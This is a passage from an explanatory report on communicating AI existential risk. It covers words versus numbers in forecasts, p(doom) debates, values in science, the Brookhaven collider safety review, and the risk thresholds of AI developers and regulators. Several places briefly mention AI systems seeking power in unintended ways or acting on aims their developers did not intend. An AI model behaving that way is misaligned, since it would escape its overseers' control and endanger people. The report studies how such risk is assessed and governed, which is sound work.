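But the two versions may not have conveyed the same risks. For the chance of harming civilians, the researchers translated "unlikely" as 35%, although an earlier review of how people interpret the word had put it at 16%. Readers of the numerical version may therefore have been more cautious because the mission seemed more dangerous, not because numbers encourage caution.

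In the second experiment, people estimated probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who used numbers gave more extreme estimates than those who used words, and their Brier scores were 14% worse among the officials and 11% worse among the online participants. The gap shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers translated the words according to their usual meanings instead of the official scale. The difference was not significant among the more accurate half of the participants.

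In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found no meaningful difference between words and numbers in surveys of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

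Avoiding numbers is therefore a poor cure for overconfidence. A short warning before people make their estimates may do more good.

### Whether this evidence applies to existential catastrophe

The tournament forecasts had an average time horizon of 76 days, while an estimate of the risk by 2070 has a horizon of decades. Friedman and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how precision affects accuracy over several years.

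The tournament also identified its superforecasters by their results, which nobody can do for forecasters of extinction, so readers cannot tell whether a particular person's distinction between 1% and 3% means anything. Even in the tournament, most forecasters' distinctions among very low probabilities added little accuracy. These results are therefore only weak evidence that "5%" would be a more accurate forecast of an AI catastrophe than "very unlikely".

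The evidence that numbers are clearer applies more directly, because a reader can misunderstand "very unlikely" whether or not anyone can ever check the forecast. If the analyst writes "5%", readers learn what she believes, even if she is wrong.

None of these experiments used claims about AI. Researchers could test how people interpret such claims by randomly showing each person one version, such as "5%", "at least 0.1%" or "unacceptably high", then asking what probability the writer would give and whether the writer thinks the risk is acceptable. This would show whether people mistake a judgement about acceptable risk for a prediction.

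### Lower bounds and best guesses

Numbers can also mislead when the speaker publishes only some of them. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report, Bensinger objected that readers anchor on a floor such as Karnofsky's "at least 10%" and never learn the real estimate. He saw this as part of a wider habit among people worried about AI of publishing low figures.

In another example, a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would have given more than 10% to a similar claim. If so, the range left out the view of most specialists, and the summary didn't mention this. One commenter offered to bet against Bensinger's figure, and Carlsmith's own evidence also counted against it. Bensinger also argued that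 the range should be wider if AI is hard to forecast, an argument that doesn't depend on what the specialists think.

Bensinger suspected that authors were trying not to sound alarmist. Each may have a sensible reason to choose a low figure, but if they all do, the public gets a distorted picture. He compared this to experts playing down their worries in the early days of COVID-19.

Carlsmith agreed that publishing low figures has serious downsides. He thought a cautious planner should concentrate on the higher estimates, and considered giving these more prominence in his report. But he wanted to keep this separate from what he believed. Raising a best guess to be on the safe side would also mislead readers, and he had tried to avoid erring in either direction.

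The analyst can keep her estimate separate from her caution in the same way. If she wants to be cautious, she can set a stricter limit or require more confidence before calling a project safe, but her best guess should stay at 5%.

Another commenter doubted that anyone should put probabilities on a six-step argument. Carlsmith answered that even tentative numbers are easier to disagree with than phrases like "high enough to worry about". Suppose two people use this phrase about AI. One thinks the risk is 2%, because she expects governments to act after the first serious accidents. The other thinks it is 50%, because he expects them to do nothing. They appear to agree, and may never discuss how governments respond to accidents. If each had given a probability for every step, they would have seen the disagreement immediately.

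The analyst's verdict depends only on her lowest figure, so she might publish only that figure. Readers would then anchor on 0.1%, although her best guess is 50 times as high.

### The case against talking about p(doom)

People often repeat a number without its caveats. Carlsmith published his 5% estimate with a wide range and a warning, but a headline has room only for the 5%. An analyst can make this omission less likely by putting the range in the same sentence as her best guess, though she can't prevent people from cutting it.

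King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects to the term itself. King argues that it has no agreed definition and that listeners have to accept two strange things at once, because most people are unused to explicit probabilities and also find the claim about AI strange. Opponents can then dismiss both the figure and the danger as made up. Campaigners persuaded the public to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without centring the discussion on specific probabilities.

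People can also use a figure to show which side they are on. According to King, some people who worry about AI quote a high p(doom) for this reason, and the group celebrates when somebody powerful uses the term. Their opponents call them "doomers" and can dismiss the whole group as soon as one member argues badly. People who would lose standing with their friends by lowering their estimate have a reason not to lower it, which makes the estimate less informative. King describes the essay as "complete speculation", informed by arguments on Twitter, and offers no data on how common any of this is.

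One commenter replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks people out much more than how they express that belief. The same commenter thought that plain sentences such as "It's risky" invite the answer that all technologies are risky and people are still alive, which is hard to respond to without mentioning probabilities. King accepted this, but preferred to let the other person bring up probabilities first.

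Another commenter argued that p(doom) estimates are at best correct to within a factor of ten, so almost any figure is compatible with anything from no risk to near certainty. That conclusion does not follow if the factor of ten applies to the odds, as a reply suggested. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1%, and odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53%. This range is too wide for most planning, but all of it is above the analyst's limit of 0.01%, so even this rough an estimate would support her verdict.

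### Holding the speaker to account

Other people can score a forecaster who gives numbers, at least over many forecasts, but not one who uses words with no fixed meaning. As Friedman and colleagues point out, "high confidence" might mean 70% or 90%, so if the event happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was better or worse than one of 80%. Vague wording also lets forecasters reinterpret what they said once they know the outcome. Organisations may prefer such wording. According to Friedman, US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

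A claim that a risk is "unacceptably high" is hard to check. If no catastrophe happens by 2070, the speaker can say that humanity was lucky. The speaker can also change what level of risk counts as unacceptable without anyone noticing. An estimate of 5% is only slightly easier to check, because the absence of a catastrophe would be very weak evidence against it.

If the analyst states her limit and range, people can check long before 2070 whether she applies the same limit to other technologies and whether she changes it when a project she likes exceeds it. They can also dispute her reasons for starting the range at 0.1%.

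She can add short-term forecasts that people can score. For instance, she could estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause $1 billion of damage by 2030. A bad record on such questions would be a reason to doubt her judgement about AI, though a good one would not prove her right about extinction.

In the second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people who answered in numbers were more certain than those who answered in words. This is some evidence against the fear that forecasters will hedge if others can hold them to a number. But the participants had little to lose by being wrong, and an expert with a public reputation to protect might behave differently.

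### Rewriting a vague statement

Suppose the analyst has drafted this sentence:

> AI poses an unacceptably high risk to humanity.

It leaves out the event, the period, the limit and her reasons. She could write instead:

> The risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is higher than anyone should accept. I would accept at most 0.01% over the whole period, because I think the catastrophe would be about 10,000 times as bad as the benefits of advanced AI would be good. I think a catastrophe is unlikely, but my best guess is still 5%, and my range is 0.1% to 40%. I get the 0.1% by giving each of six steps towards catastrophe the lowest probability I find credible. Some people give lower figures, including Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, but I know of no argument that justifies them. If all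 six of my lowest probabilities were a third lower, the bottom of my range would be just below my limit, and I would withdraw the claim that the risk is too high.

A reader who disagrees can now see which part of the argument they reject. Someone who thinks LeCun is right can defend a lower probability for one of the six steps. Someone who would accept a 5% risk in exchange for faster growth and longer lives can agree with her whole range and dispute the 10,000. The last sentence is meant to keep readers from taking "higher than anyone should accept" as a prediction of disaster.

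The statement is too long for a headline or a speech. A shorter version could be:

> The risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 is unacceptably high. My best guess is 5%, with a range of 0.1% to 40%, and nobody should accept more than 0.01%.

This leaves out her reasons, which she can publish separately. The numbers should stay in the sentence, because most readers in Budescu's study misunderstood the IPCC's words even when they could open a table of definitions with one click.

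## Deciding who may call a risk unacceptable

In her rewritten statement, the analyst says that nobody should accept a risk above 0.01%. A critic could agree with all her probabilities and still object to that clause. Her training helps her judge how likely a catastrophe is, but it gives her no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The critic thinks that the public or its representatives should choose the limit, and that an expert who calls a risk "unacceptable" is passing off a political decision as a scientific finding.

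### Whether scientists can leave the judgement to others

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only when its probability is above 99%. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that an atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question at all.

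Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so a scientist who accepts that it contains no live virus is deciding for users with very different needs. If she reports a probability of 99.9%, each user can apply their own standard.

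Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 99.9%. Jeffrey answered that being 99.9% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

If Jeffrey is right, the analyst should publish her probabilities and leave out the word "unacceptable". But then readers have to set their own limits, which may differ enormously. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower.

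Jeffrey's advice is also harder to follow for someone who reports a range, because she has to decide which probabilities to leave out, and her values can affect that decision before she says what risk is acceptable. Suppose two analysts have the same evidence and are equally unsure whether to take LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% seriously. One is more afraid of false reassurance and leaves it out, so her whole range is above the limit. The other is more afraid of a false alarm and includes it, so he can't give a verdict.

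Heather Douglas developed this side of the argument in 2000, using research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as healthy makes people more likely to be exposed to a poison. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on such choices. Douglas thinks values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but must not replace it. Because a false alarm would be harmful, the analyst could therefore ask for strong reasons before dismissing LeCun's figure. But she could not use her wish for governments to restrict AI as a reason to dismiss it.

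Gregor Betz defended the separation of science and values in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for instance by giving a wider range or stating their assumptions as conditions. The analyst's conditional claim about her six lowest credences meets this standard because it is arithmetic. But a policymaker still has to know whether the credences are sound. If the analyst widens her range until nobody could reasonably dispute it, it will probably include figures below her limit, and she will have no verdict to report.

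Values can also affect which events count as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that influential definitions of existential risk include a permanent failure to reach advanced technology, even if people live sustainably and fairly for another billion years. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. The analyst counts a loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so her 5% already depends partly on a view about what makes a future worth having.

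An analyst can't remove every value judgement from her work, but she can leave the largest one, how much risk is acceptable, to somebody else. An inspector who reports that a factory exceeds the legal limit for a pollutant doesn't have to defend the limit. Similarly, if Parliament had set a limit for the risk, the analyst could write "the risk exceeds the limit that Parliament set". Without such a limit, "the risk exceeds what I think anyone should accept" is a moral opinion. She may express it like any other citizen, as long as she makes clear that it is hers.

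### How physicists declared the Brookhaven collider safe

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start colliding gold nuclei at almost the speed of light in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) recounts how the public came to worry about it. Readers of *Scientific American* feared that the collider would make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it could not, but that it might produce "strangelets", particles of a hypothetical form of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb one ordinary nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this implausible, but journalists were soon asking about it.

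The laboratory's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Another member, Robert Jaffe, told MIT's student newspaper that Marburger thought ignoring even an absurd safety question would damage the laboratory's reputation too much. The panel found no credible way for the collider to cause a catastrophe and no reason to delay it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced this on 6 October, two days after the laboratory had celebrated the collider's commissioning.

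The panel had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist and that the collider could not make them if they did. It also used the Moon's survival through billions of years of similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, to calculate upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. The bounds ranged from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions. As Kent points out, the panel wrote that even the weakest bound left "a comfortable margin of error", but it did not say how large a risk would have been too large.

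A second group worked at CERN, which was planning a similar experiment. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the fact that stars are not exploding more often than astronomers would expect. They calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, this gives at most

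2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous strangelets a year

or one in 500 million years. They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if one strangelet is expected over a period, the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Their bound therefore allowed the collider to be more likely than not to destroy the Earth within the time they called safe.

Kent judged each bound by asking whether people would be happy to go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. The table converts both groups' bounds into expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive.

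| Bound on the risk over ten years | Probability | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's first report, weakest bound | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Panel's revised report, weakest bound | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN group, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| CERN group, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Panel's first report, strongest bound | 1 in 5 billion | 1.2 |

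These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. But if a laboratory reassures people with a bound of 1 in 10,000, its evidence cannot rule out 600,000 expected deaths.

Kent later guessed how the panel had made its mistake. On its most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. For a collider risk of p, the Moon's chance of surviving is therefore roughly

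e^(−10,000p)

This chance is practically zero if p is close to 1, so the Moon's survival is strong evidence against such a high p. But if p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the Moon's survival is hardly surprising. The panel had ruled out a near-certain catastrophe, but not a small yet still very serious risk of one.

After Kent's criticism, the panel improved its weakest bound to 1 in 100,000 and removed the comforting description. In the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write that they "do not attempt to decide" what upper limit on the risk is acceptable. They also relied less on evidence from the Moon. The original conclusion cited existing empirical evidence as well as theory, according to Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*, while the revised version rests mainly on theory and says that the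 evidence from space is not central. This was wise, because the collider smashes gold into gold, and the Moon provides no useful bound if only such collisions can make dangerous strangelets. Kent (2000) writes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the panel noted this problem in its analysis but left it out of its summary.

Jaffe and colleagues judged whether the risk was acceptable, even though the panel seemed to have taken Jeffrey's advice by leaving the decision to others. They wrote that their physics arguments excluded a dangerous event "beyond any reasonable level of concern", but they stated no limit for acceptable risk. They also gave no probability that their theoretical arguments were wrong, so anyone who did have a limit could not have applied it.

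The correction had little practical effect. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again or tell the public about the changes. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

The collider may well have been safe, and Kent did not claim otherwise. But the fact that it has run safely since then does not show that the panel's wording was justified, because a collider with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too. An unsupported verdict gave the public too much reassurance at Brookhaven, although people usually worry that experts who call a risk unacceptable without support will cause needless alarm.

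### Whether governments may restrict people because of a disputed risk

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It needs reasons it can explain to the public, especially when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Companies and researchers who use these models would suffer a definite loss to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using risk forecasts for their own decisions.

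One reply is that allowing a dangerous activity also imposes on people, because those who never agreed to the risk have to live with it. A government that lets a company build a system that might kill everyone must believe the risk is small enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. If the state may not act on controversial beliefs, it is hard to see how it could either ban the system or permit it.

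Defenders of the principle could answer that a government coerces people when it bans something but not when it permits it. This distinction matters to many people, but it is weaker when the activity endangers others. Governments already stop people from storing explosives in blocks of flats, and few would call this an unjustified limit on freedom. The distinction also does not apply to Brookhaven, where the state itself was running the experiment, since the US Department of Energy owns the laboratory.

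Despite this objection, a government still has a duty to explain its decision, whether it permits or bans an activity. A threshold statement makes this easier, because the government has to defend only the limit and the lowest credible probability, not an exact estimate. A rule that restricts freedom only slightly, such as a requirement to report accidents, needs a less convincing explanation than a ban.

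Narayanan and Kapoor's caution is justified in one respect, because a verdict of "unacceptable" can be used to justify harmful measures. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and that the threat of extinction would be an ideal excuse. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for each disaster's size and severity. This is only a correlation, as governments with more of these powers may differ in other ways. Still, people who call a risk unacceptable should consider what a government might do in response.

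### Who should set the limit

Experts understand the hazard best, but they may have a stake in the answer. Physicists want to run experiments, and people who have spent their careers warning about AI may find it hard to call the risk acceptable. Experts' views on acceptable risk may also be unusual. Kent thinks it unsatisfactory for scientists chosen by a laboratory to decide what risk is acceptable by their own standards, even if they are sincere.

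Companies, including AI developers that judge their own systems, have a more direct conflict of interest. The law normally deals with this by making companies pay for the damage they cause. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English judges held that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land does so at their own peril. Johnson observes that a catastrophic and irreversible risk is "at everyone's peril", since nobody can compensate millions of dead people. The threat of paying damages therefore gives a company too little reason to be careful.

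Regulators have more experience setting limits and usually don't profit from the activity. But government agencies can be lenient when they judge their own projects. According to Johnson, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies over a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started its collider after a report whose weakest bound allowed a risk a hundred times as high for every person on Earth.

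NASA also judged its own risks when it sent the *Cassini* spacecraft, which carried plutonium, past the Earth at high speed in 1999. It put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million and predicted about 5,000 deaths if one happened. Outside scientists predicted between 200,000 and 40 million deaths. If the chance was one in a million, the expected number of deaths was 0.005 using NASA's estimate and 40 using the highest outside estimate. NASA also put the chance that a software error would send *Cassini* off course at 3 in a trillion. *Cassini* passed safely, but weeks later NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because its software had mixed up units of measurement.

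Johnson proposes that US courts should hear challenges to such projects and judge the risk without deferring to the agency. People can rarely bring these cases now. The main law that allows claims against the federal government exempts decisions left to an agency's discretion, and it provides only money after the harm is done. Judges have no stake in an experiment and are used to hearing experts disagree. But they can rule only on cases that somebody brings, and without an agreed limit on risk, each judge would have to set one.

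Legislatures have the clearest authority to choose a limit, because voters can remove their members. British ministers' judgement about Canvey Island, after a debate in Parliament, shows that elected politicians can set such a limit for industrial accidents. Extinction is a harder case, because one country's legislature would be deciding for the whole world, and future generations have no vote.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss policies for reducing existential risk and approve or reject them. Their reasons are that the public bears the risk, that diverse groups make better judgements than small elites, and that voters are unlikely to approve extreme measures that could kill them. They point out that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching policies, which suggests that citizens can take a large and distant danger seriously.

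The first reason is the most convincing. The second relies partly on a mathematical model by Hong and Page in which varied groups solve problems better than groups of the best individuals. Everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a better solution, but people choosing a risk limit disagree about that, so the model cannot show that an assembly would choose well. An assembly would also depend on experts to explain the evidence, and whoever chose the experts could influence the result. The case for letting an assembly set the limit rests on its members being typical of the people at risk, whether or not they are better at choosing.

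Kent argues that the limit, whoever sets it, should be agreed before anyone assesses a particular experiment. Researchers should then investigate, well in advance, whether the experiment meets the limit, and the debate should include experts with no stake in it. He doubts that everyone will agree on an exact figure, but thinks published arguments for different limits would be better than leaving each laboratory to improvise. In his 2000 paper, he also recommends appointing one team to argue that an experiment is safe and another to look for flaws in the argument.

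Agreeing on a limit first makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. If the US government had set a limit of one in a billion before the Brookhaven review, the panel could not have presented 1 in 10,000 as comfortable. It would have had to show that its theoretical arguments were strong enough to lower the estimate to one in a billion. An agreed limit would also constrain people who warn of danger. If a citizens' assembly had set a limit of 1% for AI by 2070, the analyst could argue that the assembly had chosen badly, but she could not report that the risk exceeded the limit, because her range starts below it, at 0.1%.

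## Reading the risk statements of AI developers and regulators

Kent wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone judged a particular experiment. AI developers now commit to limits in advance, under promises they made in 2024 and European rules that took effect in 2025. But they mostly choose the limits themselves, and the limits usually describe what an AI model can do, without giving a probability of harm.

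### What "intolerable" means in the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised to monitor how close their models come to these thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them.

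The commitments give no figure for how much risk is intolerable. Each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and has to explain how it decided and give examples of intolerable situations. It may define the threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. An "intolerable" risk is therefore one that exceeds the company's own threshold, and two companies can set very different thresholds while both keeping the commitments. Governments could narrow the difference. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds.

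The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that the same model's risk can be tolerable or intolerable, depending on its safeguards. Suppose a company would accept at most a 0.1% chance that its model enables a terrible attack, and the chance without safeguards is 2%. If the safeguards remove 99% of the risk, 0.02% remains and the company can release the model. If they remove only 90%, 0.2% remains, which is above the company's limit. A reader told that a model's risk is tolerable or intolerable needs to know whether the company is counting its safeguards and how well they work.

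### What "acceptable" means in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the word "acceptable". Its safety chapter concerns "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Signing the Code is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from August 2026, for example by recalling a model.

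Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, describes what they have to do:

- **Estimate the risk.** They estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They may give ranges, such as a percentage and an amount of damage in euros, but they may also use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".
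- **Define tiers.** They divide each risk into measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk to the definition.
- **Leave a safety margin.** They allow for improvements after testing, for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards.
- **Justify the decision.** They tell the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, how large the margins are and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold.

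Suppose a company's next tier starts at a score of 60% on a test of hacking ability, and its model scores 52%. The company thinks that better tools could add 5 points after release and that its testers may have missed another 6. Adding these margins brings the score to 63%, so the company should treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

The Code sets no general limit such as 1 in 10,000. Each signatory must choose and defend its own criteria for acceptable risk. But a signatory that cannot tell whether a risk is acceptable may not go ahead, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is stricter than letting a developer proceed until somebody shows that the risk is too high, but weaker than Kent's proposal, because the developer also makes the initial judgement. The AI Office can, however, assess whether the developer complied.

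AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the requirement to define tiers in advance because it leaves a company less discretion when it is about to release a model. A company can still change its tiers later, but it must record how and why, so outsiders with access to the record can see whether it moved a limit just before a model would have crossed it.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

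Developers can test how many hacking tasks a model completes, but they cannot measure the chance that somebody will use it to cause a disaster, because that also depends on who wants to attack, what defences they face and which other tools they have. Suppose a model raises a criminal group's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%. If ten such groups each try once a year, the model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year on average. If a hundred try, it adds two, even though its test score is the same.

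Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy's aim as keeping catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped this promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors, so in those cases a finding that the risk is too high need not stop its work.

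Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, provides for Risk Reports on the company's models and external reviews of those reports. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to pick only sympathetic reviewers, but it does not give reviewers a threshold for unacceptable risk.

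Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The levels for misuse describe in words how a model could help people cause severe harm, or cause it without help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that DeepMind's framework did not include details of the analysis behind the levels, and that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its own thresholds. Both companies had promised such explanations in Seoul. Without them, a reader who learns that a model is below a threshold cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

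Reaching a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses thresholds as tripwires, which can lead it to withhold a model or stop developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI use them more like ladders, where each level triggers stricter safety and security measures. One company may therefore withhold a "critical" model, while another may release it with more protection.

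Regulators can use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a cruder substitute for risk. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass this limit within a few years. Some experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found such limits useful because outsiders can check them, while others thought companies could game them. The experts widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

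### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies first set a risk threshold, the level of risk they would accept, and use it to help set their capability thresholds. They recommended that companies then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Suppose 20 groups want to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 0.2%. If a company decides that its model must not raise this by more than 0.1 percentage points, the total can rise to at most 0.3%, and each group's chance to about 1.5 in 10,000. The capability threshold is then the level at which a model makes each group 50% more likely to succeed. The company's testers have to find tasks that show when a model has reached this level.

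If the number of groups doubles to 40, the total without AI is 0.4% and is allowed to rise to 0.5%, so the model may now raise each group's chance by only a quarter. A company that never states its risk threshold has no reason to notice that its capability threshold has become too lenient.

Koessler and colleagues say the main advantage of risk thresholds is that they are more principled. People care about test scores only because of the harm a capable model could do. Stating a level of risk also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. The company can check whether its limit for hacking allows more expected harm than its limit for biological weapons, which it could not learn by comparing scores on two unrelated tests.

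The main disadvantage of a risk threshold is that nobody can reliably tell whether a model meets it. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Suppose a company could release a model only if Carlsmith's six-step argument gave a risk of 1% or less. Lowering every credence by a quarter would reduce the result from 5.1% to 0.9%, and an outsider would find it hard to call any one of those changes dishonest.

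Capability thresholds reduce this problem but do not remove it. A company can still test its model half-heartedly, or set the threshold so high that no model will reach it soon. But an independent evaluator with access to the model can repeat a hacking test and show that the company's score was too low, which nobody can do with an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable, and that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set those thresholds. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still list how to tie risk criteria meaningfully to harm as an open problem. Developers rely on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advised, but seldom derive them from a stated level of risk. Some connect them to general descriptions of harm that don't include its likelihood.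 Ziosi and colleagues point out that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because nobody can say how much risk the safeguards need to remove.

### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Many developers report marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, but the baseline varies. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

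Suppose the yearly chance of a certain disaster is 0.20% with a new model on the market. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of disaster at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A world without such AI | 0.10% | +0.10 percentage points |
| The company's previous model | 0.18% | +0.02 percentage points |
| A competitor's model | 0.21% | −0.01 percentage points |

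The company could truthfully write that its model doubles the risk, adds little to it, or is safer than the alternative. If the company's limit is an increase of 0.05 percentage points, the model fails against the first baseline and passes against the other two.

A moving baseline can also conceal a gradual increase in risk. If every new model is 10% riskier than the one before, each step looks small, but the risk is 2.6 times the original after ten releases and almost 11 times after 25. A rule that permits a small increase each time therefore sets no limit on the total risk. European transport regulators avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so their baseline can move only towards greater safety.

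Marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, a company that withholds its own may prevent very little harm. But if five companies each justify their models by pointing to the other four, the total risk can be far above anyone's limit while each company's contribution looks negligible. A government deciding whether society faces too much risk therefore needs to consider the total.

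A similar problem arises when a single model poses many dangers. Ten unrelated risks of 0.009% each are below the analyst's limit of 0.01%, but together they come to about 0.09%. Signatories of the EU Code have to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on judging overall risk, partly because it is hard to add a loss of privacy to a loss of life. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For risks of the same catastrophe, a limit on the total settles this question, because any one risk above the limit puts the total above it too.

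### Reading "very low" and "low"

Companies publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it and what they found. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the assessment as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. In September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

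The terms "very low" and "low" do not specify a harm, period or limit. "Very low" could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe, which is ten times the analyst's limit, or a one in a billion chance, which is far below it. The change from "very low" to "low" suggests that the risk rose, but readers cannot tell whether it rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

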